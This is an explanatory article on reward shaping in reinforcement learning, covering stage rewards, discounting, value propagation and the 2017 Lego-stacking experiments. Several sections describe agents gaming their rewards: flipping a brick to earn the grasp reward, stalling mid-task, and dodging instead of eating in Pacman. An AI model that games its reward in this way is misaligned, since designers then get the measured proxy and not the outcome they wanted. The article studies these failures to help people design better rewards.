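# Rewarding the early stages of a task: when intermediate rewards help a learning agent and when they mislead it

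## The problem: tasks with several stages and one reward at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events, such as 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move. Nobody shows the program the right moves, so it has to try moves and keep track of the rewards that follow.

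Learning from rewards works badly when a task is long and the only reward comes at the end. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a brick and set it on top of another one, and until it receives a reward, it has no evidence that one movement is better than another. Designers therefore often reward the early parts of the task too, giving a small reward for getting the hand to the brick and a slightly larger one for lifting it. These intermediate rewards can determine whether an agent learns the task at all, but they can also lead the arm to lift the brick and hold it in the air until time runs out.

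### States, actions and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The agent chooses according to its policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

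"More" refers to the return, the total reward that the agent collects in one attempt at the task. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the next one counts at all.

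Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and then 1. Its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it had taken two extra steps with no reward first, the 1 would have arrived at the fifth step and the return would have been 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Discounting therefore favours finishing early. It also means that distant rewards add little to the return. A reward of 1 at step 100 adds only about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so designers tend to keep γ close to 1 for long tasks.

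In most methods, the agent estimates returns in advance. The value function, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward itself. For example, if a robot arm is rewarded only for stacking two bricks, it gets no reward for holding one a centimetre above the other, but that state can have a high value because the stack is nearly complete. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

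An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats, from any state. Its Q-function, Q*, makes acting well easy, since the agent need only pick the action with the highest Q* in each state. Q* also obeys an equation that many learning algorithms exploit:

Q*(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × the highest Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The algorithm repeatedly moves its estimate of the left side slightly toward the right side. In the three-step example, the first success moves the estimate for the last action toward 1. Later updates move the estimate for the action before it toward 0.9, and the one before that toward 0.81, so a reward at the end of a task gradually affects choices at its beginning. But this process can't start until an attempt succeeds, because attempts that earn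 0 leave no reward to pass back.

To get that success, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best. If it explores too little, it may never discover a better approach, but it has to stop exploring at some point to benefit from what it has found. A common method for robots is to add random noise to the action that the policy recommends. This can be enough when a reward is a few lucky movements away, but it works poorly when the reward depends on hundreds of movements in the right order.

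### Reaching, grasping and stacking

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm a task of this kind. The arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on a second brick. Each action set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. The state contained the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. Each attempt lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

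The task has three stages: reaching the brick, grasping it, and stacking it. Whether the arm can stack the brick depends on how it grasped it.

The task reward is the reward for the outcome the designer wants, which here is the stacked bricks. If the agent gets only this reward, its reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only when the whole task is complete. Sparse rewards are easy to write down and hard to cheat, because the designer only has to specify what counts as finished, but they make exploration difficult. Popov and colleagues found that an exploring arm could succeed by chance at grasping alone, or at stacking if it started with the brick in its gripper, but was very unlikely to do both in sequence.

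A dense reward gives information at most or all steps. The documentation of panda-gym, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that includes stacking, describes it as a reward that rises as the agent gets closer to completing the task. For reaching, the designer can use minus the distance between the hand and its target, so the reward rises as the hand gets closer. For stacking, the right measure is less obvious. The distance between the two bricks does not change while the empty hand moves to the first brick, even though that movement is progress.

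Any reward that a designer adds to the task reward in order to guide learning is a shaping reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes such rewards as supplements that encourage progress toward highly rewarding states. A stage reward is a shaping reward for being in a stage or completing one. One set of payments in the Lego study combined two stage rewards with the task reward:

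| Stage | Condition that the simulator checks | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The middle condition checks the brick's height as a stand-in for a grasp. The researchers reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. Stage rewards generally depend on stand-ins like this because a simulator can measure positions and distances more easily than it can detect a good grasp.

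The table doesn't specify how often the agent receives each reward, and this matters a great deal. The agent receives a per-step stage reward at every step while the stage is complete. It receives a one-time bonus once per attempt, when it first completes the stage. Suppose two robot arms each make an attempt of 150 steps, without discounting. Both have the hand at the brick from step 21 and the brick in the air from step 51. One arm then stacks the brick, which is in place from step 101 to the end, while the other keeps holding it. In the per-step version, an arm receives at each step only the reward for the furthest stage that is complete at that moment. In the one-time version, it receives each of the three rewards, including the one for stacking, at most once.

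| Behaviour | Return with per-step payments | Return with one-time payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches, grasps and stacks | 30 × 0.125 + 50 × 0.25 + 50 × 1 = 66.25 | 0.125 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.375 |
| Reaches, grasps and holds | 30 × 0.125 + 100 × 0.25 = 28.75 | 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375 |

Stacking earns the highest return in both columns. With per-step rewards, every further second of holding (20 steps) adds 5 to the return, while with one-time bonuses it adds nothing. One-time bonuses require a little extra bookkeeping. Something has to record which bonuses the agent has already received, and the agent's state should include that record. Otherwise, two states that look identical to the agent will give different rewards. Popov and colleagues evidently used per-step rewards, because their successful policies earned average returns above 100, a total that three one-time bonuses could not reach.

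### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term is older than the robots. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals* (1951), wrote that rewards let a trainer shape an animal's behaviour much as a sculptor shapes clay. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), this was the first use of the term in print, though Skinner and two students had first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. They too had started with a sparse reward. After a long wait for a swipe that they could reward, they settled for anything that faintly resembled one, perhaps at first just a look at the ball. Skinner's example for readers at home is a dog that learns to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer gives food at first for almost any movement, then for turning toward the cupboard, then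 only for moving nearer to it, and finally only for bringing the nose close to the handle. Each time the trainer demands the next approximation, the food for the previous one stops. A dog that merely faces the cupboard, having learned to do so a minute earlier, now gets nothing for it. (Withdrawal has its own risk: Skinner warned that a trainer who holds back food for too long at this point may lose the facing response and have to go back for it.)

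A typical reward function for a robot does not withdraw early rewards in this way. It gives 0.25 for lifting a brick on the first attempt and still gives 0.25 on the hundred-thousandth, long after the arm has mastered lifting. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, distinguish two meanings of "shaping". In research on animals, it means reinforcing successively better approximations of a behavior. In reinforcement learning, it more often means adding an extra signal to the environment's own reward, so that the agent receives the sum of the two. A designer could imitate Skinner and lower the early rewards as training goes on, but someone, or some rule, would have to determine when. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) remarked that constantly adjusting rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubted whether the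 same holds for robots and algorithms.

### Learnable, and still the right task?

A designer who adds stage rewards needs to know whether the extra reward makes the task learnable, and whether the behaviour that earns the most reward still finishes the task. A stage reward can do one without the other. For example, a robot arm may need a reward for lifting a brick in order to learn to lift it, but that reward may be large enough that the arm learns never to put the brick down.

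A small change to the example above makes stacking the bricks less rewarding than holding one. Suppose the per-step rewards for reaching and grasping stay the same, but the attempt ends as soon as the bricks are stacked, with a single reward of 1. The arm that stacks now earns 3.75 + 12.5 + 1 = 17.25, while the arm that holds the brick to the end still earns 28.75. Wiewiora describes the general danger that the agent settles on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, in practice, designers spend a substantial amount of time tuning shaping rewards to find an acceptable compromise between learning that converges and rewards that represent the behaviour they want.

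Partial completion is behaviour that earns the rewards for some stages without reaching the intended outcome, such as when the arm lifts the brick and holds it instead of stacking it. It has two possible causes, which look the same on video. The agent may not have discovered stacking yet, which is an exploration problem that longer training or better guidance may fix. Alternatively, holding may earn more reward than stacking, as it does in the last calculation. In that case, the agent has already found the best policy available to it, and more training will only improve its holding.

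When holding really does earn more reward, partial completion is also specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their Lego example, the designers rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it. An agent can also undo a stage and repeat it to collect its reward again. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a faulty specification, not a faulty learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poor one misses, so a badly chosen stage reward can look fine until the agent becomes very good at earning it.

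## How rewards for early stages speed up learning

Designers use stage rewards despite their risks because an agent that receives only the task reward may never learn the task. Stage rewards make the agent more likely to find behavior worth repeating. They also come sooner after the actions that earned them, so the agent can work out faster which actions those were.

### Finding the first success

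Suppose a robot arm moves at random and has a one in 100 chance of completing each of the three stages of brick stacking, provided it has completed any earlier stages. The arm then reaches the brick in one attempt out of 100, also grasps it in one out of 10,000, and completes the whole task in one out of a million. With attempts of 7.5 seconds, as in the Lego study, an arm rewarded only for completing the task would move for about 87 days before its first reward.

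If the designer also rewards reaching and grasping, the first reward arrives after about 100 attempts. Once the arm has learned to reach, it grasps by chance in about one attempt out of 100, and once it has learned to grasp, it stacks by chance about as often. The first successes at all three stages therefore take roughly 300 attempts, or 40 minutes, plus the time needed to learn each stage after its first success. For n stages, the first successes take about 100 × n attempts, compared with 100ⁿ if only the final stage is rewarded.

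This calculation assumes that the arm learns a stage after succeeding at it once. If each stage takes 20 successes instead, the total rises to 6,000 attempts, which is still far below a million. The calculation also assumes that the arm performs a learned stage every time, and the total is more sensitive to this assumption. If reaching and grasping each succeed only half the time, the arm gets a chance to stack in one attempt out of four, and the first stack takes 400 attempts instead of 100. In a task with ten stages, the same unreliability would raise the number of attempts for the last stage to about 51,000. The calculation also fails if the arm learns to grasp the brick in a way that makes stacking impossible, or if it stops exploring once it can reliably earn a reward.

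The figure of 1 in 100 also depends on how the agent explores. In *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, Martin (2003) noted that on complex problems a random policy's chance of reaching the goal can be vanishingly small. The chance was higher in his own test problem, riding a simulated bicycle to a goal 1 km away. He drew random weights for a very simple steering rule and kept them for the whole ride, and between 0.3% and 0.55% of these rules reached the goal consistently. A few hundred random draws would therefore find a good one. By his account, an earlier learning system with shaping rewards took 4,200 attempts to reach the goal for the first time. So when an agent seems unlikely to find the goal by chance, the solution is sometimes a simpler policy rather than more rewards.

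A model's initial success rate affects how much it learns when only full solutions are rewarded. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The training method compares several attempts with one another, so the model learns little when they all fail. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On the harder puzzle FlowFree, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The paper's remedy was to give partial credit for intermediate properties of a solution, so the model can learn before full solutions become common.

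### How value spreads backwards from a reward

Even after a success, the agent has to connect the reward to actions that it took many steps earlier. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied this part of the problem separately from exploration. They assumed that the program already knows where every action leads and only has to calculate the values. It does so by synchronous value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and then updates all states at once, round after round:

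new V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of [ r + γ × old V(s′) ]

As in the earlier three-step example, value passes back from the goal and shrinks by a factor of γ per step. Here it moves back exactly one step per round. With a goal reward of B, a state d steps from the goal has this value after k rounds:

V(s) = γ^(d−1) × B if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always picks the highest-valued option is guaranteed to get from the start to the goal only if the calculation of those values runs for at least as many rounds as there are steps between the two. In the small walled grid that Zhai and colleagues use as an illustration, that is 8 rounds.

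They then add two checkpoints, each with its own reward. Every route to the goal passes through both in the same order, and the agent can visit each only once per attempt. Value now spreads backwards from the goal and both checkpoints at once. Value from the goal doesn't have to reach the start, because the agent can follow rising values to the first checkpoint, then to the second, and then to the goal. The number of rounds falls to the longest gap between neighbouring checkpoints (counting the start and the goal as checkpoints), which is 3 in this grid. The agent still takes the shortest path.

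The position of the stages matters more than their number because the longest gap alone determines the number of rounds. If the goal is 100 steps away, nine evenly spaced checkpoints cut the number of rounds from 100 to 10, but placing them on the first nine steps cuts it only to 91. Similarly, dividing reaching into many small stages helps little if stacking remains a single long one.

The proof applies to environments without randomness and to checkpoints with equal, positive rewards. It also requires that the agent can't revisit a checkpoint, which is the most restrictive condition for robots. A one-time bonus meets this condition, as does a key that the agent can't put down again, but the per-step rewards in the Lego study don't. The drop from 8 to 3 is in rounds of value iteration, not attempts at the task. A robot can't update the value of a state it has never visited, so the drop doesn't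 include any reduction in exploration from the checkpoints.

A distant goal also makes good and bad actions hard to tell apart. Suppose a wrong step adds two steps to the agent's path, one out and one back, and the goal gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, the right action is better by 0.125 if the goal is 5 steps away, but by only 0.001 if it is 50 steps away. Small errors in the estimates can hide the smaller difference. Littman (2022) observes that many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour but different learning speeds, and recommends choosing rewards that make the gap between good and bad actions as large as possible and reduce how far ahead the agent has to look.

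### Paying for food and paying for survival

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect with a learning agent in a small game of Pacman. The player wins by eating all the food pellets on the board and loses if the ghost catches it. Winning always gave a reward of 10 and losing −10. They varied the reward for eating a pellet, which the player could earn only once for each pellet, and in one version they also gave a reward of 1 for every move the player survived. They trained the agent with Q-learning, in which the agent updates its estimates from its own moves as it plays, and measured win rates over 1,000 test games.

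| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | Wins after 500 games | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Food rewards greatly improved the agent's results after 1,000 games but made almost no difference after 2,500. Without them, the agent won almost none of its first 1,000 games and then improved abruptly, as we would expect if the reward for winning helps only once it propagates back to the opening moves. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in a very different task, turning a crystal to a target orientation. An agent without rewards for turning in the right direction learned more slowly but eventually performed equally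 well.

With the survival reward, in the last row of the table, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. The reward looks harmless because a player has to survive to win, but before discounting, surviving ten more moves earns as much as a win, and a win ends the game. The win rate was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether survival had become more rewarding than winning or the survival reward had only slowed learning.

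In another example from Zhai and colleagues, a checkpoint gives a reward of 100, the goal gives 10, and the agent can collect the 100 repeatedly by walking into a wall to stay at the checkpoint. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The program's best policy is to stay, however many rounds of value iteration it runs, which is a simple case of stalling. Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for anything the agent can repeat, and they point out that OpenAI's system for the team battle game Dota 2 fits this pattern. It received 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower, but 0.006 for gaining gold, which it could do repeatedly.

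### Faster learning, longer routes

Most tasks have several routes to the goal, which pass different checkpoints. An agent that has done only a few rounds of value iteration heads for the nearest checkpoint, then for the nearest one from there. Since it can't visit any checkpoint twice, it eventually runs out of them and reaches the goal. It learns this behavior quickly because it only has to look as far as the next checkpoint, but the route it takes may be longer than necessary.

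The guarantee for this case is rather weak. Suppose checkpoints are at least h steps apart and each gives a reward of b. A checkpoint one step further away than the nearest might be the first in an endless series, worth up to b / (1 − γʰ) on arrival. The nearest checkpoint is certain to be the better choice only if γ + γʰ is at most 1. At γ = 0.9, this requires checkpoints to be at least 22 steps apart. The theorem also limits how large the goal reward can be compared with b. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked in experiments with much shorter gaps.

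Those experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In a maze with a single path, Zhai and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the exit and, in one version, 1 for each marked square along the way. They trained 100 agents with each version. After 36 attempts, all 100 agents with the extra rewards reached the exit, compared with 10 of the 100 without them. In a grid with three routes behind locked doors, agents could also earn 2 for picking up a key or opening a door. After 40 attempts, 90 of the 100 agents with these extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of the 100 with the goal reward alone.

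In a third grid, used to test the detour, the shortest route took 12 steps and a longer one passed more keys and doors. All agents received a reward of 2 for each key or door, and the reward for the goal was 10 in one version and 1,000 in the other.

| Training attempts | Agents that reach the goal (reward 10 / reward 1,000) | Average steps with goal reward 10 | Average steps with goal reward 1,000 |
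| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 99 / 100 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100 / 100 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100 / 100 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100 / 100 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

With a goal reward of 10, every agent settled on the 24-step route because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a reward after 12 steps is worth 31% of its original value, and a reward after 24 steps is worth 9%. Taking the short route to a goal worth 10 therefore gains about 2.25, which is less than the agent earns from the additional keys and doors on the longer route. If the goal is worth 1,000, the gain is about 225. The agents still needed 150 attempts to reach that goal reliably, and roughly 3,000 to do so by the short route. Training can stop early if the task only needs to get done, but if speed or wear on the robot matters, training has to run much longer and the goal reward has to be large.

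The researchers repeated these tests with DQN, A2C and PPO, three common methods that replace the table of values with a neural network. The networks received the grid as an image. All three methods learned faster with rewards for keys, doors and marked squares, and all three took the shortest route when the goal was worth 1,000 and a longer one when it was worth 10. The researchers ran the training ten times per method, in very small worlds. The results are good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one algorithm, but they provide little evidence about robots with continuous movements.

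### How many attempts can shaping save?

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that there is more theory on whether shaping is safe than on whether it helps. Well-known proofs show that certain shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but Bahrpeyma finds only a few partial analyses of the benefit.

The oldest of them is from *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003). It defines the reward horizon, H, as the number of decisions an agent has to make before it can reliably tell from the rewards whether the first one was right. Laud and DeJong describe a simple algorithm that tries every plan of H steps from a state, keeps the first action of the best one, and moves on. With four actions, each with a predictable result, there are 4ᴴ plans, which is 64 for H = 3 and 65,536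 for H = 8. The learning time grows exponentially with H. It also depends on the number of states that a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. Frequent rewards don't shorten the horizon if they are misleading, because the best plan over the next H steps has to begin with an action that is right for the whole task.

They also tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker, trained with ordinary Q-learning in attempts of about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that was known to work and changed only its timing, giving the average after every action, every 5 actions or every 15. The walker needed 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 attempts respectively to first average 11 metres, and 7,000 without shaping. The fivefold gain from rewarding every action is substantial, but far smaller than the exponential gain in the theory.

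A theorem in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares agents with and without a shaping reward, and with and without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. When the two numbers that describe the problem's size, n₁ and n₂, are both 20, an agent with only the task reward needs more than a million attempts on average. Adding the exploration bonus reduces this to 840, and adding both the bonus and the shaping reward reduces it to at most 42. In this setting, the shaping reward lets the agent learn a complete policy as soon as it first succeeds, but doesn't help it reach that first success. The stage rewards in the brick example help with both, because the designer knows the early stages in advance.

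Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked what such advance knowledge is worth to an agent that already explores well. Their starting point is an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. This is much better than random movement, but in the worst case the agent still has to visit every state. In the modified version, the designer supplies a rough estimate of how valuable each state is, along with a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. The algorithm uses the estimate in two ways:

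- It scales the bonus, so the agent spends less effort on states that can't be worth much.
- It caps the calculated value of each state at β times the estimate. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under this generous cap, the agent soon drops it, and with it every state that only this action leads to.

In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left, the agent doesn't need to explore the right half. The researchers proved a limit on the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy. The main part of this limit grows with the square root of the product of the number of attempts and the number of remaining states. If the estimate rules out half of the states, the average shortfall per attempt therefore falls to a given level in about half as many attempts. The smaller bonuses also reduce the number of attempts needed, especially in long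 tasks.

Simulations confirmed the pattern, but the researchers made their estimates by randomly distorting the correct values, which a designer would not have. Moderate distortions made little difference, while large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors where only a few paths lead to the goal. The method also differs from adding stage rewards to the return, so the results show how much good hints can help, but not what a particular set of rewards for reaching and grasping will achieve.

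Later work compares a single reward for the whole attempt with separate rewards for its steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts an agent needs grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function, if it sees only the total reward. With a reward for each step, the number grows only with d². But they also proved that a single final reward is enough for efficient learning in a broad class of problems where one modest collection of experience can cover whatever any policy might do. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that learn from existing records. If the records cover the relevant behaviour well, having only the total reward makes learning harder by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the task. In both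 papers the step rewards are true parts of the task reward, not hints added by a designer. Still, the results suggest that step-by-step rewards help most when the agent would otherwise have little chance of gathering good examples.

### When stage rewards bring no gain

An agent that already succeeds fairly often, like the video model in its mazes, can learn from the task reward alone. Shaping also helps little when the agent has only one direction to explore. Gupta and colleagues found large gains from shaping in a corridor that led both toward the goal and away from it, but much smaller gains in a corridor that led only one way.

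A badly chosen stage is probably the more common problem in practice. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers to name useful intermediate states for three tasks and compared those states with randomly chosen ones. For a simulated arm that had to pick up a box and move it, all five volunteers named the same two states: reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box, and grasping it. The agent received credit for each state it reached in order, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

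| Task and measure | Random states that lie on a best route | Chosen by people | Chosen at random | No stage rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four connected rooms: attempts until the agent needs 100 steps | about 65% | 18.8 | 18.7 | 27.7 |
| Pinball: attempts until the agent needs 1,000 steps | about 20% | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 |
| Pick and place: training rounds until 60% success | none | 75 | 175 | 110 |

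Rewarding randomly chosen states worked as well as rewarding human-chosen ones in the four rooms, where most of the random states lay on the way to the goal. In the pick-and-place task none of them did, and the arm took longer to learn than with no stage rewards. Learning to move the gripper to an arbitrary point brings the arm no closer to lifting the box. Results in the pick-and-place task varied a lot between training runs, and only the difference between human and random choices was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the random stages didn't help than that they slowed learning.

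Even well-chosen stages can fail if the designer rewards them badly. Okudo and Yamada also tried a version that gave the agent credit only while it was in a chosen state and removed the credit when it left. In the four rooms, with the same states that people had picked, this agent took 175 attempts to get down to 100 steps, over six times as many as the agent with no stage rewards. The size of the stage reward also mattered. In both navigation tasks the best setting was a hundredth of the goal reward, and in the four rooms a stage reward as large as the goal reward made performance worse. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of the underlying measure of progress as critical to making this kind of shaping effective.

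## The Lego-stacking experiments of 2017

The reaching, grasping and stacking task described earlier comes from a DeepMind study in which Popov and colleagues trained the same simulated arm with four reward functions. When every attempt began with both bricks on the table, the arm learned to stack them under only one of the four reward functions. While designing the rewards, the researchers also found three ways that rewarding an early stage led to the wrong behaviour.

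### Each half of the task on its own

The researchers modelled the arm closely on the Jaco, a commercial robot arm in their laboratory. For each condition they trained ten agents, which differed only in the random numbers that their neural networks started with. After every 30 training attempts they ran 10 test attempts and recorded the average return.

The learning method extended DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the Q-function and another to choose actions that score well on that estimate. DDPG stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. The original DDPG updates its networks once for every step the arm takes. Popov and colleagues tried up to 40 updates per step, and for the main experiments they ran 16 copies of the learner in parallel.

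Before turning to the whole task, the researchers trained agents on each half separately, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In one half the arm had to lift a brick off the table, and in the other it started with the brick in its gripper and had to stack it. With 40 updates per step, the first agents succeeded at stacking after 200,000 steps (about 1,300 attempts) and at grasping after 300,000 (about 2,000 attempts). With one update per step, agents made no visible progress on stacking in a million steps, and only a few learned to grasp.

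The agent could therefore learn each half of the task from a sparse reward, provided the algorithm made good use of its data. So when an agent fails to learn, the reward may not be the cause. The agent's inputs also mattered. Learning took two to three times as many steps when the researchers left out the distance between hand and brick, even though the agent could in principle work it out from its other inputs.

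### Four reward functions

All four reward functions give the arm 1 at every step while the bricks are stacked. They differ in what the arm receives before that. The first gives nothing, the second adds the grasping reward, and the third adds the reaching reward as well. The fourth also includes two terms that change smoothly with distance:

approach term = 0.125 × (1 − tanh²(w₁d₁))

carrying term = 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(w₂d₂))

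Here d₁ is the distance from the hand to the first brick, and d₂ is the distance from that brick to its place on top of the second. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each term is largest at a distance of zero and shrinks as the distance increases. The constants w₁ and w₂ determine how quickly each term shrinks.

| Situation at a given step | Stack only | Grasp and stack | Reach, grasp and stack | All of these plus distance terms |
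| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand away from the brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Hand at the brick | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the agents learned | Nothing | To grasp, slowly | To grasp, much faster | The full task |

The first result is what would be expected given the chance of succeeding at random. The second and third show stage rewards helping with one stage at a time. A reward for grasping let the agent learn to grasp, and a reward for reaching let it learn to grasp sooner.

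Neither the second nor the third reward function led to stacking. Once the brick is in the air, both give 0.25 per step whether the arm moves it towards the second brick or away from it, so the agent still has to find the stacking position by chance. The carrying term instead increases the reward as the brick approaches that position. If w₂d₂ falls from 2 to 0.5, the reward per step rises from about 0.27 to 0.45, so the agent can tell a good movement from a bad one long before the bricks touch.

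The fourth function added both distance terms at once, so strictly speaking the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference. The carrying term is much the likelier candidate, because agents without either term had already learned to grasp. (The paper's discussion of the results calls the reaching reward in the third function distance-based, although its formula gives a fixed amount. If the discussion is right, the carrying term was the only new ingredient.)

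Popov and colleagues considered an agent robust at stacking if its average return was above 100. An arm that only holds the brick just short of its place earns less than 0.5 per step, or less than 75 over the 150 steps, so it can't pass this test. Even with the most generous intermediate rewards, the arm must stack the bricks within the first 100 steps, or 5 seconds, to get a return above 100.

### Three failures along the way

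The researchers list three unexpected failures from the design process and illustrate them in a video. They give no counts, so the examples show that such failures can happen but not how often.

In the first case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. This is an unsuitable completion, in which the agent completes a stage in a way that makes the next one harder or impossible. The grasp condition checks only the height of the brick, so an arm that holds the brick at an awkward angle, or with its fingers in the way of the second brick, earns the same 0.25 as an arm that holds it well. A better grip earns no extra reward until the agent starts to stack successfully, and the bad grip may prevent it from ever doing so. To correct its grip, the arm would have to put the brick down and temporarily give up the reward.

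In the second failure, the agent didn't stack the bricks because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The paper doesn't say exactly where the gap was, but the two conditions leave room for one. As the arm lowers the brick, the brick may drop below the height that counts as a grasp before it is close enough to its final position to count as stacked. For those few steps the reward falls to 0.125 or less. An agent that has never reached the other side of the gap has only ever lost reward by lowering the brick, so it stalls, meaning that it stays in the rewarded stage instead of going on to the next. (Whether crossing the gap pays in the long run depends on the size of the rewards, the length of the gap and the discount factor.)

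In the third and most famous failure, the agent flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Some points on the brick can rise 3 cm only if the arm holds it, but turning the brick upside down raises its underside that far without a grasp. The designers' check therefore counted the flipped brick as lifted. This is a false completion, in which the agent meets the measured condition for a stage without doing the stage.

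### How the flipped brick is usually told

The flipped brick became well known through the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues. The agent received the same reward whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, however high it was. Readers naturally take the article's wording, that the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face", to mean that a higher face earned a higher reward.

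With a fixed reward, flipping the brick earned the full reward for the grasping stage, and it was easier than lifting the brick high or stacking it. If the reward had grown with height, flipping would have been a poor solution, because the arm could have earned more by lifting the upside-down brick as high as it could reach or by putting it on top of the other one.

The article also uses the flip to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. It suggests that a fuller specification would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. But the agent exploited the reward for grasping, an intermediate stage. The published reward functions count the bricks as stacked only if the first brick is inside a small box above the second. The box is defined relative to the second brick, which the arm may have pushed or turned.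 A flipped brick lying on the table doesn't meet this condition.

The Lego case shows that a designer can specify the goal adequately and still reward the intermediate steps badly. Flipping may not have been the best the agent could do. If the amounts were already those in the published table, flipping could earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 per attempt, while an agent that stacked the bricks halfway through would earn at least 75 from that point on. On those numbers, learning got stuck on flipping even though stacking earned more. A better reference point fixes this, but anything that lets the agent discover how much more stacking earns might also work.

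### Starting partway through the task

Changing where the agent's attempts begin can let it discover this. Popov and colleagues tried two versions. In the simpler one, some attempts started with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. With only the task reward, the agents still learned nothing, presumably because too much of the task lay between the two starting points. With the second reward function, which rewards only grasping and stacking, some agents now learned the full task. Agents given the full set of rewards also learned faster and more reliably than before.

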